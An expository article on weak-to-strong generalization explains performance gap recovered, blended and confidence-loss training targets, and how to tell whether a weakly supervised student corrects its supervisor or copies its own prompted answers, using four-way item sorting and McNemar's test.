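# How to tell whether a weakly supervised strong model corrects its supervisor or repeats its own prior answers

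## The experiment, its score and the blended training target

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a large machine-learning model trained on answers from a smaller, less accurate model can become more accurate than the smaller one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set up the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). It was a small-scale version of a problem they expected later, when people would have to supervise AI systems on work too difficult for people to grade. A small language model took the place of the human supervisor, and a large one took the place of the future system. Pretraining on a great deal of text should already have given the large model most of the relevant knowledge, so the small model's answers only had to draw it out. This is elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has rather than teaching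 it something new.

The gain over the small model has two possible sources. The large model may learn what the task is from the small model's imperfect answers, and then answer correctly where the small model was wrong. Or it may give much the same answers after training as it would have given to a plain prompt, which were already better than the small model's. In that case, the training added little to what a plain prompt would have achieved.

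### Three training runs and a ratio

Burns and colleagues split a labelled dataset in half. They trained a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels of the first half, then used its predictions on the second half as weak labels. On language tasks the weak labels were soft, meaning probabilities such as 0.7 instead of a yes or no. They trained a large pretrained model, the student, on these weak labels, and a second copy of the large model on true labels. The second copy's test accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do with correct supervision.

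The language tasks came from 22 public datasets, which the team turned into two-answer questions with balanced classes, so guessing scores 50%. The team also ran the experiment on chess puzzles and on the human preference data used for ChatGPT. All the models were pretrained members of the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

The score is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

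PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

A student at the ceiling scores 1, and a student no better than its supervisor scores 0. For a worked case, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, give all the numbers. Their weak supervisor, the one-billion-parameter open model OLMo2-1B, averaged 43.1% on five multiple-choice benchmarks of science and everyday reasoning. The 13-billion-parameter model of the same family reached 74.7% after training on that supervisor's labels and 81.2% after training on true ones. So PGR is (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 31.6 / 38.1, or about 0.83. (This supervisor had no initial training on true labels, unlike those of Burns and colleagues, but the arithmetic is the same.)

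A positive PGR is a little odd, because training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, errors included. A student that matched them perfectly on new items would score exactly 0, which is what Burns and colleagues expected from plain training with unlimited data. A positive PGR therefore depends on the student failing to match the weak labels where they are wrong, which gave researchers a reason to change the training target.

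### Mixing in the strong model's own answer

Take a two-answer task with the answers coded 0 and 1. Let the weak label be the supervisor's probability for answer 1. Let the prior prediction be the probability that the strong model gives when prompted, before any training on weak labels. The blended target is a weighted average of the two:

t = (1 − k) × weak label + k × prior prediction

When k = 0, this is ordinary weak-to-strong training, and when k = 1, the weak labels drop out of the target. For values in between, the result can be called a self-trusting student, because training rewards it for agreeing with its own predictions as well as with the weak labels.

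The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −[t ln q + (1 − t) ln(1 − q)] for a student that outputs probability q, and it is smallest when q equals t. Because the loss is linear in t, training on the blend is the same as minimising the sum of two losses, one toward the weak label with weight 1 − k and one toward the prior prediction with weight k. Speech engineers had used the same identity to adapt a recogniser to a new speaker. *Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model* (2018) notes that penalising divergence from the original model's outputs amounts to changing the training target.

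Suppose, for illustration, that an item's weak label is 0.7 and the strong model's prior prediction is 0.1. With k = 0.25 the blended target is 0.55, which still favours the supervisor's answer. With k = 0.5 it is 0.40, which favours the strong model's own answer. The target crosses 0.5 at k = 1/3. That threshold would be higher if the supervisor were more confident and lower if the prior were more confident. If both numbers are on the same side of 0.5, however, no value of k moves the target to the other side. So when both sources are wrong, the target is wrong too, and the student can get the item right only through what it learned from other items.

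How large should k be? An older literature on mislabelled photographs has an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation*, averaged each noisy label with the prediction of a separate, fixed model that had trained on a small clean dataset. Write E₁ for the average squared error of the weak label, E₂ for that of the prior prediction, and C for the average product of the two errors. The squared error of the blend is then

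(1 − k)² E₁ + k² E₂ + 2k(1 − k) C

Li and colleagues assumed independent errors and dropped the last term. The best weight is then k = E₁ / (E₁ + E₂), and the blend's error, E₁E₂ / (E₁ + E₂), is lower than either source's. For example, if the supervisor is wrong on 30% of items and the prior on 10%, with every answer a hard 0 or 1, the best k is 0.75 and the blend's squared error is 0.075.

The dropped term matters on a two-answer task, because an error there can only point away from the truth. When both sources miss an item their errors have the same sign, and for hard answers C is simply the share of items that both get wrong. In the illustration, chance overlap would make C equal to 0.03, and the best achievable error rises to about 0.086. Now suppose that the supervisor also misses every item that the prior misses, so that C is 0.10. The best k becomes 1. The ideal target is then the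 prior prediction itself, and any weight on the weak labels makes it worse. Whether a blend has anything to gain from the supervisor thus depends on which items each source gets wrong, and two accuracy figures do not contain that information. (Squared error in the target is also only a rough guide to the accuracy of the student, as Li and colleagues acknowledged.)

The result of training on blended labels is known exactly in one setting, where the student is linear in its labels, as in ridge regression on fixed features. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that training such a student on a mixture of labels gives the same result as training one student per source and mixing their outputs. Full fine-tuning of a language model breaks this equality, so nobody can infer its result from the two sources alone.

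*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) includes an early test of something close to a blend with k = 1/2. OpenAI's hosted models did not allow changes to the loss, so the training data included each question twice, once with the weak supervisor's answer and once with the strong model's own. Accuracy rose, but the student picked up less of the style that the supervisor was meant to teach. One would expect this trade-off from k, because putting more weight on the prior preserves the strong model's existing abilities but also reduces what it learns from the supervisor.

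### A target that moves with the student

The best-known self-trusting method does not use the prior prediction at all. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues replaces it with the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, rounded current prediction)

CE is cross-entropy, and α corresponds to k. By the same linearity, the student trains toward (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded prediction. Over the first fifth of training, Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the rest. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the predictions in each batch rounded to 1. This threshold uses the knowledge that the classes are balanced, but using it made little difference for most model pairs and datasets.

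A fixed prior pulls the student toward the same stored number for each item throughout training, whereas a moving target depends on the student's current output. Take the invented weak label of 0.7 again, with α = 0.5 and a threshold of one half. The target is 0.85 if the student's output is above one half and 0.35 if it is below. Each target is on the same side of the threshold as the output that produced it, so both positions are stable, and the student's early drift determines which one it settles into. At α = 0.25 the lower position is no longer stable, because its target would be 0.525. That is enough to move the student over the threshold, where the target becomes 0.775. A heavily weighted confidence term can therefore preserve a disagreement with the supervisor indefinitely, whether or not the student is right.

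The idea goes back to Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), who tried rounded and unrounded versions on image tasks in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*. The unrounded version in effect penalises uncertain predictions. They warned that too much scepticism toward the labels risked producing "a delusional agent". Li and colleagues objected that a model that has learned only from the noisy labels makes predictions closely correlated with them, so mixing those predictions into the targets adds little information. This objection is weaker for a pretrained language model, which brings in knowledge from elsewhere, though it probably gets stronger as training goes on.

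A gain is harder to explain with a moving target than with a fixed one. A fixed prior prediction is recorded before training starts, so one can compare the student with it item by item. Under the confidence loss, the answer that gets reinforced may be the strong model's original one or one the student has just learned from weak labels on other items. The warm-up makes these harder to tell apart, since the weak labels make up nearly all of the training target in the first steps.

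Newer methods can combine both kinds of target. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic searched for better weak-to-strong methods, with PGR as the score to maximise. One of the resulting methods starts from the frozen strong model's prior predictions and estimates, for each item, how much to trust the weak label relative to them. After a first round of training, it re-estimates that trust, also using the student's own predictions. On a chat-preference task, it reached a PGR of 0.78, compared with 0.23 for the best of four hand-tuned earlier methods.

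### What the confidence loss achieved

The method's best-known result came from pairing the smallest supervisor with the largest student, where the confidence loss raised median PGR across the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. The largest students also had the highest α, so the comparison across sizes varies both student size and α. OpenAI's own announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), said that the method still failed on ChatGPT preference data.

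The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, later repeated the test with public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. They based PGR on ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, instead of accuracy. Every model was already near perfect on four of their 25 datasets. On the remaining 21, the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy 16 times, but a one-sided paired t-test gave p = .135 and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test p = .079. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the higher p-values from these tests suggest that where the confidence loss did worse, the margins were large compared with those of its wins. EleutherAI called the evidence for a positive effect weak. They also noted that Burns and colleagues had seen little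 benefit at comparable model sizes, so the two results do not really conflict.

Two papers from 2025 tested the loss on the even smaller GPT-2 models, using a dataset about harmless responses. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* set α at 0.2 and found a slight improvement. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, the loss scored 94.51% against 93.88% for plain cross-entropy with one pair of models, but slightly lower than cross-entropy with the other two pairs. None of these small-model tests covered the conditions under which the large effect appeared.

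### The comparison that PGR leaves out

PGR is calculated from the supervisor's accuracy, the student's accuracy and the ceiling. It leaves out the strong model's accuracy before training on weak labels, which can be high. On chess, some of the students trained by Burns and colleagues scored below the same model with no fine-tuning. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report this initial accuracy for every model and measure recovery from it instead of from the supervisor's accuracy. The table shows both scores for plain training on weak labels.

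| Strong model | Supervisor | Strong model, untrained | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Share recovered over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.83 | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.97 | 87% |

Training on weak labels raised Qwen3-14B's score by 6.6 points but OLMo2-13B's by only 0.9, from 73.8%, although both students look successful by PGR. These are net gains, so a 0.9-point gain could come from a student that kept nearly all its old answers or from one that fixed many errors while introducing almost as many new ones. PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with the strong model's unaided answers, so it doesn't measure how much of the score the strong model would have earned by repeating its prior predictions.

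## What separates correcting an error from copying a prior

Comparing the student's accuracy with the strong model's prompted accuracy still doesn't show how the weak labels affected the student. Suppose a test has 100 items with two possible answers each. The supervisor gets 70 right, the prompted strong model gets 80, and the trained student also gets 80. At least three different students could have that score.

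A copying student repeats its prior predictions, so its 80 right answers are the same 80 it got right before training on the weak labels. At most, the labels taught it to reply in the expected format, which a line of instructions could also do.

A choosing student follows the supervisor on some items and its prior on others. In the illustration, it might lose 6 answers that its prior had right and gain 6 that only the supervisor had right. A student that chose well would gain many more than it lost. The weak labels give a choosing student answers that its prior lacked, and evidence about where the supervisor is reliable. But on a two-answer task, a student that only chooses between the two sources must be wrong on every item where both are wrong.

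A correcting student has learned the task from the weak labels as a whole, and can be right even where neither source was. It might fix 5 of the items that both sources missed and slip on 5 that the prior had right. Labels on other items must then have made the difference, and *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a condition under which they can: items with wrong labels need many neighbours with right ones. A student that treats similar items alike then has trouble fitting the wrong labels. (The paper's term "pseudolabel correction" is broader than correcting as defined here. It covers any gain over the training labels, including one that comes from copying a good prior.)

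Real students probably mix copying, choosing and correcting. If the prior was right on an item, any of the three can produce the right answer, so overturning a supervisor's error doesn't show which one the student used. Telling them apart requires a record of whether the supervisor, the prior or both were wrong on each test item.

Some methods decide during training when to use the weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bases this decision on a classifier that predicts whether the strong model can answer a question correctly. With GPT-2 as supervisor, PGR rose from 61% under the confidence loss to 65% on SciQ's science questions, and from −11% to 15% on BoolQ's yes/no questions. With a stronger supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, it rose from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA, a reading task. Using the weak labels selectively evidently helped, but the strong models may just have kept more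 of their prior answers.

### The elicitation view and the objection to it

Is a right prior answer that survives training a success? The elicitation view, on which Burns and colleagues based their experiment, leads to a yes in four steps:

1. Pretraining has already given the strong model most of the knowledge that the task requires.
2. The weak labels therefore only have to indicate which task people want done.
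3. A student succeeds if it applies its own knowledge to that task.
4. So a right prior answer that survives training on wrong labels is a success.

The objection accepts that the answer is right and denies that the method deserves credit for it:

1. If the strong model already gives the right answer to a prompt, nobody needed the weak labels to get it.
2. A student that keeps its prior also keeps the prior's mistakes.
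3. Weak supervision matters most on tasks where people cannot check the strong model's own answers, and some of those answers will be wrong.
4. So success on tasks with a good prior is poor evidence that the method will work on the tasks that matter.

The claim about pretraining has good support. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students from 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models, using one-billion-parameter models as supervisors. The students predicted which of two replies people would find more helpful or harmless. Those trained from the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not beat their supervisors, but those from later checkpoints did. Success also correlated with how well a linear classifier could read helpfulness or harmlessness from the strong model's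 activations, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data.

It is less clear that weak labels only have to identify the task. EleutherAI suggested a Bayesian reading, in which the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude heuristics than for the truth, but the strong model starts with a higher prior probability on the truth. That prior helps only if pretraining made the truth salient. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests in which something else was more salient. On a dataset of political claims, for example, a speaker's political leaning was more salient to the model than whether the claim was true, and most elicitation methods found the leaning even though the prompt clearly asked about truth. The objection predicts this failure, since a self-trusting student would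 reinforce whatever the strong model already found salient. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but they noted that its confidence losses resemble the methods they did test.

Training on wrong labels can destroy a model's right answers, as it did for the chess students that fell below their own untrained accuracy. Defenders of the elicitation view can therefore argue that preserving those answers is worth something. But leaving the model untrained would have preserved them perfectly, so their survival counts in a method's favor only when compared with a worse way of training on the same labels.

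The objection holds only if the strong model would have answered correctly when prompted. If the knowledge was latent, the model had the relevant information but did not express it when prompted. Training that brings out such an answer has done something the prompt did not, and both sides should count it as a success. The dispute is therefore about how much of the recovered knowledge the strong model was already expressing.

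### How much a prompt could already draw out

Burns and colleagues looked into this on seven of their language tasks, which covered science questions, reading comprehension, social situations and moral judgements. They wrote one prompt per task, asking the model to respond with 1 or 0. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the item, while a 5-shot prompt adds five solved examples. For most model sizes both kinds of prompt gave poor accuracy, but the largest models did much better:

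| Method | Labels used | Result for the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None | Much higher accuracy than for smaller models |
| 5-shot prompt | Five true labels | Competitive with fine-tuning on true labels on many tasks |
| 5-shot prompt | Five weak labels | Competitive with plain fine-tuning on weak labels, or better |
| Fine-tuning with the confidence loss | The full set of weak labels | Generally better than the 5-shot prompt with weak labels |

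These results support the objection more than the headline PGR figures would suggest. The confidence loss had its large effect on the largest students, which were also the models that performed best when only prompted. However, only the zero-shot row gives prior predictions as defined here, because the 5-shot prompts contain five weak labels, which are a small amount of weak supervision. The results are also averages over tasks, so a prompted model and a fine-tuned student with the same accuracy may be right on different items.

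Burns and colleagues worried that their tasks made elicitation too easy because of "pretraining leakage": the pretraining data probably contained much of the material in some form, such as simple science questions like those in SciQ. A future model's superhuman knowledge might not appear in its pretraining data this way, and might be harder to elicit. They conjectured that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, so prompting's strong results could be partly due to old, familiar benchmarks.

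"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also includes a small experiment in which the strong models had no prior predictions to copy. They were DINO image models, which had learned from pictures without class labels and could not answer a prompt. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A linear classifier was trained on each DINO model's frozen features, using AlexNet's labels. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against 74.9%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. The knowledge was latent in the features, and the weak labels helped turn it into answers. This is the clearest case for the elicitation view, though it concerns images and students that could change only their last layer.

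For language models the evidence is less direct. In another test, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear classifiers on the strong model's final activations, and the classifiers averaged 72% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels made the true concept easier to read from the activations, which copying alone would not explain. But the comparison did not include fine-tuning on uninformative labels, so some of the improvement might come from training on the task's inputs, whatever the labels.

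Language models can certainly hold knowledge that they do not express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then compared two ways of ranking right answers above wrong ones: by the model's own output probabilities, and by a linear classifier trained on its internal activations. The classifier ranked answers better for every model, by 40% on average in relative terms, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions the classifier put the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. A wrong prior prediction therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge. (The classifier learned from answers graded against the truth, which a weak supervisor could not provide.)

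In theory, pretraining and the weak labels can also each supply part of the answer. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose pretraining has identified a small subspace of the input that matters for a task, but not the direction within it. The relevant neurons initially point in random directions inside the subspace, and training on the weak model's outputs turns many of them toward the right one. The number of examples needed grows as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, whatever the dimension of the full input. If s is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No prompt could have replaced those labels, because the network had no way to pick the direction before training on them. But the theorem's bound on the student's error in the direction is never smaller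 than the weak model's own error, so the theorem explains how labels can complete latent knowledge without showing that the student beats its supervisor on the task.

When a student is right where both sources were wrong, it may have used knowledge it already had or learned something new. We can't tell which from its test answers, and the definition of correcting covers both. An improvement over the prompt is also not necessarily due to the weak labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that several methods have matched fine-tuning on true labels using only unlabelled questions and a pretrained model. It is therefore important to include a control run without weak labels.

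### Which prompt defines the prior

So far we have assumed that the strong model has a single prior prediction for each item. In practice it has many, because its answer can change with the wording of the prompt, the solved examples in it, the order of the options and any adjustment of the model's probabilities.

A model's sensitivity to prompt wording depends heavily on how clear the prompt is. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tried ten minimal prompts and ten with explicit instructions on each of seven datasets. On the multiple-choice datasets, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2–3% across the explicit ones. Adding two solved examples per class improved results most consistently. Calibration, which rescales the probabilities so that an empty input favours no answer,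 helped nearly as much. Switching from a base model to its instruction-tuned version raised average accuracy by 6–21% on the explicit prompts, so the prior has to be measured on the same version of the model that the student starts from.

A model's average accuracy can stay stable across prompts even when some of its individual answers change between right and wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from crude scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across 12 prompts when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 0.28 to 0.005. They also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks.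 On 73% of the questions, the answer was right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12. The share was 86% on ARC-Challenge but 52% on GPQA, which has much harder science questions. Hua and colleagues read this as evidence of robustness, which seems fair for average accuracy. It is weaker support for an item-by-item comparison, because on about a quarter of the questions, whether the prior answer was right depended on the prompt.

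Sampling the same prompt repeatedly does not solve this. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), some language models asked to pick genes from experimental data gave nearly the same list every time they saw one prompt, but a very different list when the wording changed slightly. Earlier work summarised in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) found that option order matters too. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) measured accuracy differences of up to 15% between prompts for models that handle images and text, and noted that published scores often come from carefully selected prompts.

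An experimenter could therefore tilt the result without meaning to. A poor prompt makes the prior look worse, so an ordinary student seems to correct many errors. Picking the prompt with the best test accuracy makes the prior look better, and it uses true labels that weak-to-strong training is supposed to do without. A reasonable rule is to fix the prior before looking at any test labels:

1. Write several prompts that state the task and the allowed answers, with no examples labelled by the supervisor or from the truth.
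2. Drop any prompt under which the allowed answers together get very little probability. Pecher and colleagues found that prompts with higher label probabilities tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.76 in three Llama models, and this check needs no true labels.
3. Put each item to the model with the options in both orders, and record the margin each time: the log-probability of answer 1 minus that of answer 0.
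4. Average the margins over orders and prompts. The sign of the average is the prior prediction, and 1 / (1 + e^(−average)) is its probability.
5. Store these numbers before training starts.

Averaging the margin over both option orders removes a simple preference for whichever option comes first. If that preference adds b to the margin in one order and subtracts b in the other, the two cancel. Averaging does not remove a general lean toward "yes" in yes/no questions, but one can correct for that by subtracting the margin that the same prompt gives on an empty input. The rule also cannot exclude a better prompt that nobody wrote, so any claim that the labels did something a prompt could not do applies only to the prompts tried.

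Here is the rule applied to one invented item, with three prompts:

| Prompt | Margin, answer 1 listed first | Margin, answer 1 listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| B | +0.3 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| C | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Suppose that the right answer is 1, the supervisor says 0 and the trained student says 1. If prompt A alone defined the prior, the student would have kept a right answer, whereas under prompt B alone it would have corrected an error shared by the supervisor and the prior. The rule uses the average margin, +0.23, which gives answer 1 a probability of 0.56. The prior therefore counts as right, and the student's answer does not count as a correction. If the right answer had been 0, the same average would have made the prior wrong, so the rule does not favour counting the prior as right or as wrong.

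A probability of 0.56 is close to a coin toss, though, and almost any further training could push the answer either way. It makes sense to report results both with and without the items on which the prompts disagree. If leaving those items out removes most of a student's apparent corrections, the corrections may be due more to the wording of the prompts than to the weak labels.

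## Sorting test items by who was wrong

Once the prior is fixed, every test item has two answers that predate the student's training, one from the supervisor and one from the prompted strong model. Most published analyses use only the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues computed student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. They also computed it separately for the items the supervisor got right and those it got wrong.

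### Agreement with the supervisor's right and wrong answers

After plain training on weak labels, the student's agreement with its supervisor was high on every kind of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The excess must be shared errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 78%, the two must share a wrong answer on at least 8%.

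The confidence loss lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor on the language tasks, mainly on the items that the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the settings where the loss worked best, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. On a two-answer task, this happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors. Larger students also agreed with fewer of the errors than smaller students, although they had more capacity to fit the weak labels.

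Falling agreement can come from copying a good prior as well as from learning. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) treats it as a sign of learning for two methods, one of them the confidence loss, and takes the steadier agreement of its baseline (0.90 for small students, 0.87 for large ones) as a sign of limited generalization. But on a two-answer task, disagreeing with a wrong answer means giving the right one, so agreement on the supervisor's errors is 100% minus the student's accuracy on those items. A student that copies a good prior will be accurate on them too. It will also agree with most of the supervisor's right answers, because a good prior gets most of those items right. Copying the prior alone would thus produce the same lopsided drop that Burns and colleagues found. The trend with size is ambiguous for the same reason, since the largest models also had the best zero-shot accuracy.

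A side experiment by Burns and colleagues shows that the students were not simply ignoring the labels. The researchers added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's answer, so a student could match the weak labels by reading them off. Average PGR fell to about 0 for plain training and 0.05 with the confidence loss, compared with around 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The strong models had the same pretraining as before, so any good answers they started with were lost once the supervisor's errors became easy to imitate. (The added sentence may also have changed the prior itself.) The experiment helps show when prior answers survive training, but it doesn't measure how much of the original 0.8 came from them.

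Theoretical work has a similar gap. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends a line of results that tie the student's gain over its supervisor to the disagreement between them. For accuracy on a two-answer task, the exact relation is

gain over the supervisor = disagreement − 2 × share of items where the student loses a right answer of the supervisor's

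So disagreement equals gain only if the student never gets wrong an item that the supervisor got right. Li and Cai construct an example in which disagreement does not even show whether the student does better or worse than the supervisor. The supervisor and the student each make the same predictions in two scenarios that differ only in the true values. Their average squared disagreement is 1 in both scenarios, but the student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one and 3 lower in the other.

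True labels show whether the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor, but not where its answer came from. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* sorts items only by whether the weak label is right, so it does not account for what the strong model would have answered before training on those labels.

### Four groups instead of two

Adding the prior prediction divides each of the two sets in two:

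| Group | Share of test items | Supervisor | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | a | Right | Right |
| Only the supervisor wrong | b | Wrong | Right |
| Only the prior wrong | c | Right | Wrong |
| Both wrong | d | Wrong | Wrong |

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a split of this kind, but uses a strong model trained on true labels instead of the prompted one. With the prompted model, an experimenter can sort the items before training any student, then use the same groups to compare every training method.

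The supervisor's accuracy is a + c and the prior's is a + b. Let A, B, C and D be the student's accuracy within each group. Then

student accuracy = aA + bB + cC + dD

Subtracting a + c gives

gain over the supervisor = bB + dD − a(1 − A) − c(1 − C)

and subtracting a + b gives

gain over the prior = cC + dD − a(1 − A) − b(1 − B)

In each formula, the positive terms are errors the student avoided and the negative terms are right answers it lost. The formulas differ in how they treat items that only the supervisor or only the prior got wrong. When only the supervisor was wrong, a right answer from the student adds to its gain over the supervisor but not to its gain over the prior, which was already right. A student can therefore show a large gain over its supervisor just by keeping the right answers it already had.

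Some simple strategies have fixed rates, which are useful for comparison:

| Strategy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the supervisor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Repeat the prior | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always choose the source that is right, if there is one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Even perfect choosing cannot raise accuracy above 1 − d.

For a student that repeats the prior, the gain over the supervisor reduces to b − c, which is the prior's accuracy minus the supervisor's. Dividing by the same gap as in PGR gives the score that copying alone would earn:

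copy-only PGR = (prior accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

You can often calculate copy-only PGR for published results because it requires only average accuracies. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained two strong models on weak labels. For OLMo2-13B, copy-only PGR is (73.8 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1), or 0.81, and the trained student's PGR was 0.83. For Qwen3-14B, copy-only PGR is 0.78, and the trained student's PGR was 0.97.

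When the prior is less accurate than the supervisor, as was true on average for the starting models Goel and colleagues used, copy-only PGR is negative. A positive PGR in that case cannot come from copying alone, though many of the student's individual answers may still come from its prior.

The difference between PGR and copy-only PGR is the gain over the prior, divided by the gap between ceiling and supervisor.

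### Two students with the same score

Here is an invented case. A test has 1,000 items with two possible answers each, and the four groups contain 600, 200, 100 and 100 of them. The supervisor is therefore right on 700 items and the prior on 800. With a ceiling of 90%, copy-only PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. Students X and Y start from the same strong model:

| Group | Items | X right | Y right |
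|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 600 | 580 |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 200 | 200 | 130 |
| Only the prior wrong | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

X and Y both score 80%, for a PGR of 0.5, the same as a model would get by copying the prior's answers. X did copy the prior's answer on every item. Y changed 180 of the prior's answers, correcting 90 that were wrong and replacing 90 that were right with wrong ones.

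If we sort the same results only by whether the supervisor was right, X scores 67% (200 items) and Y scores 53% (160 items) on the 300 items that the supervisor got wrong. X therefore repeats a third of the supervisor's errors, and Y repeats nearly half. Overall agreement with the supervisor is 70% for X and 78% for Y. The usual interpretation is that X has generalized and Y has imitated its supervisor, but X learned nothing from the weak labels. Sorting this way is misleading because it combines 200 items that a model can get right by repeating its own prior answers with 100 that it can't.

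The four groups also help show whether the weak labels influenced Y. Y abandoned its prior answer on 130 of the 300 items (43%) where the supervisor disagreed with the prior, but on only 50 of the 700 (7%) where the supervisor agreed. Random changes during training would probably not be so concentrated on the disputed items, although the prior may also have been less certain there. Y also followed the supervisor more often when the supervisor was right (60%) than when it was wrong (35%). The difference between those two rates is the source discrimination score, J. The 30 right answers where both sources were wrong are harder to interpret, because wrong answer keys and chance can produce some of them.

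Y has no practical advantage over X on this test, but X's results give no evidence about tasks where the prior is poor. Suppose, again for illustration, that another task has groups of 300, 100, 400 and 200 items, so that the supervisor is still right on 70% but the prior on only 40%. X would score 40%. If Y's four rates carried over, which is a large assumption, Y would get 290 + 65 + 240 + 60 = 655 items right, or 65.5%. That is far better than X but still below the supervisor, so even Y's record would not justify much confidence on such a task.

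### Testing the gain over the prior

The student and the prior answer the same items, and a statistical comparison should make use of that. McNemar's test does so by counting only the items on which exactly one of the two is right. Call an item a fix if the prior was wrong and the student is right, and a break if it is the other way round. The gain over the prior is then (fixes − breaks) / number of items. The usual form of the test, given for example in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), computes

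(|fixes − breaks| − 1)² / (fixes + breaks)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Pairing results by item can detect a gain that an unpaired test would miss. Suppose a third invented student makes 90 fixes and 60 breaks on the 1,000 items, raising accuracy from 80% to 83%. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 29² / 150, or about 5.6, and a p-value of 0.018. A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of items would give a p-value of about 0.08, and the experimenter might dismiss a real gain.

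A larger net gain can be weaker evidence. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a case with 8 fixes and 1 break among 20 items. If each of the nine changes were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen 3.9% of the time. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example with a 25-to-15 split. The net difference is larger, 10 instead of 7, but the p-value is about 0.15.

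The coin-toss calculation is the exact version of the test and suits small counts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it when fixes and breaks total fewer than 25, and the formula above otherwise. But the exact version is somewhat too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favours a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For 8 fixes and 1 break, this lowers the p-value from 0.039 to 0.021.

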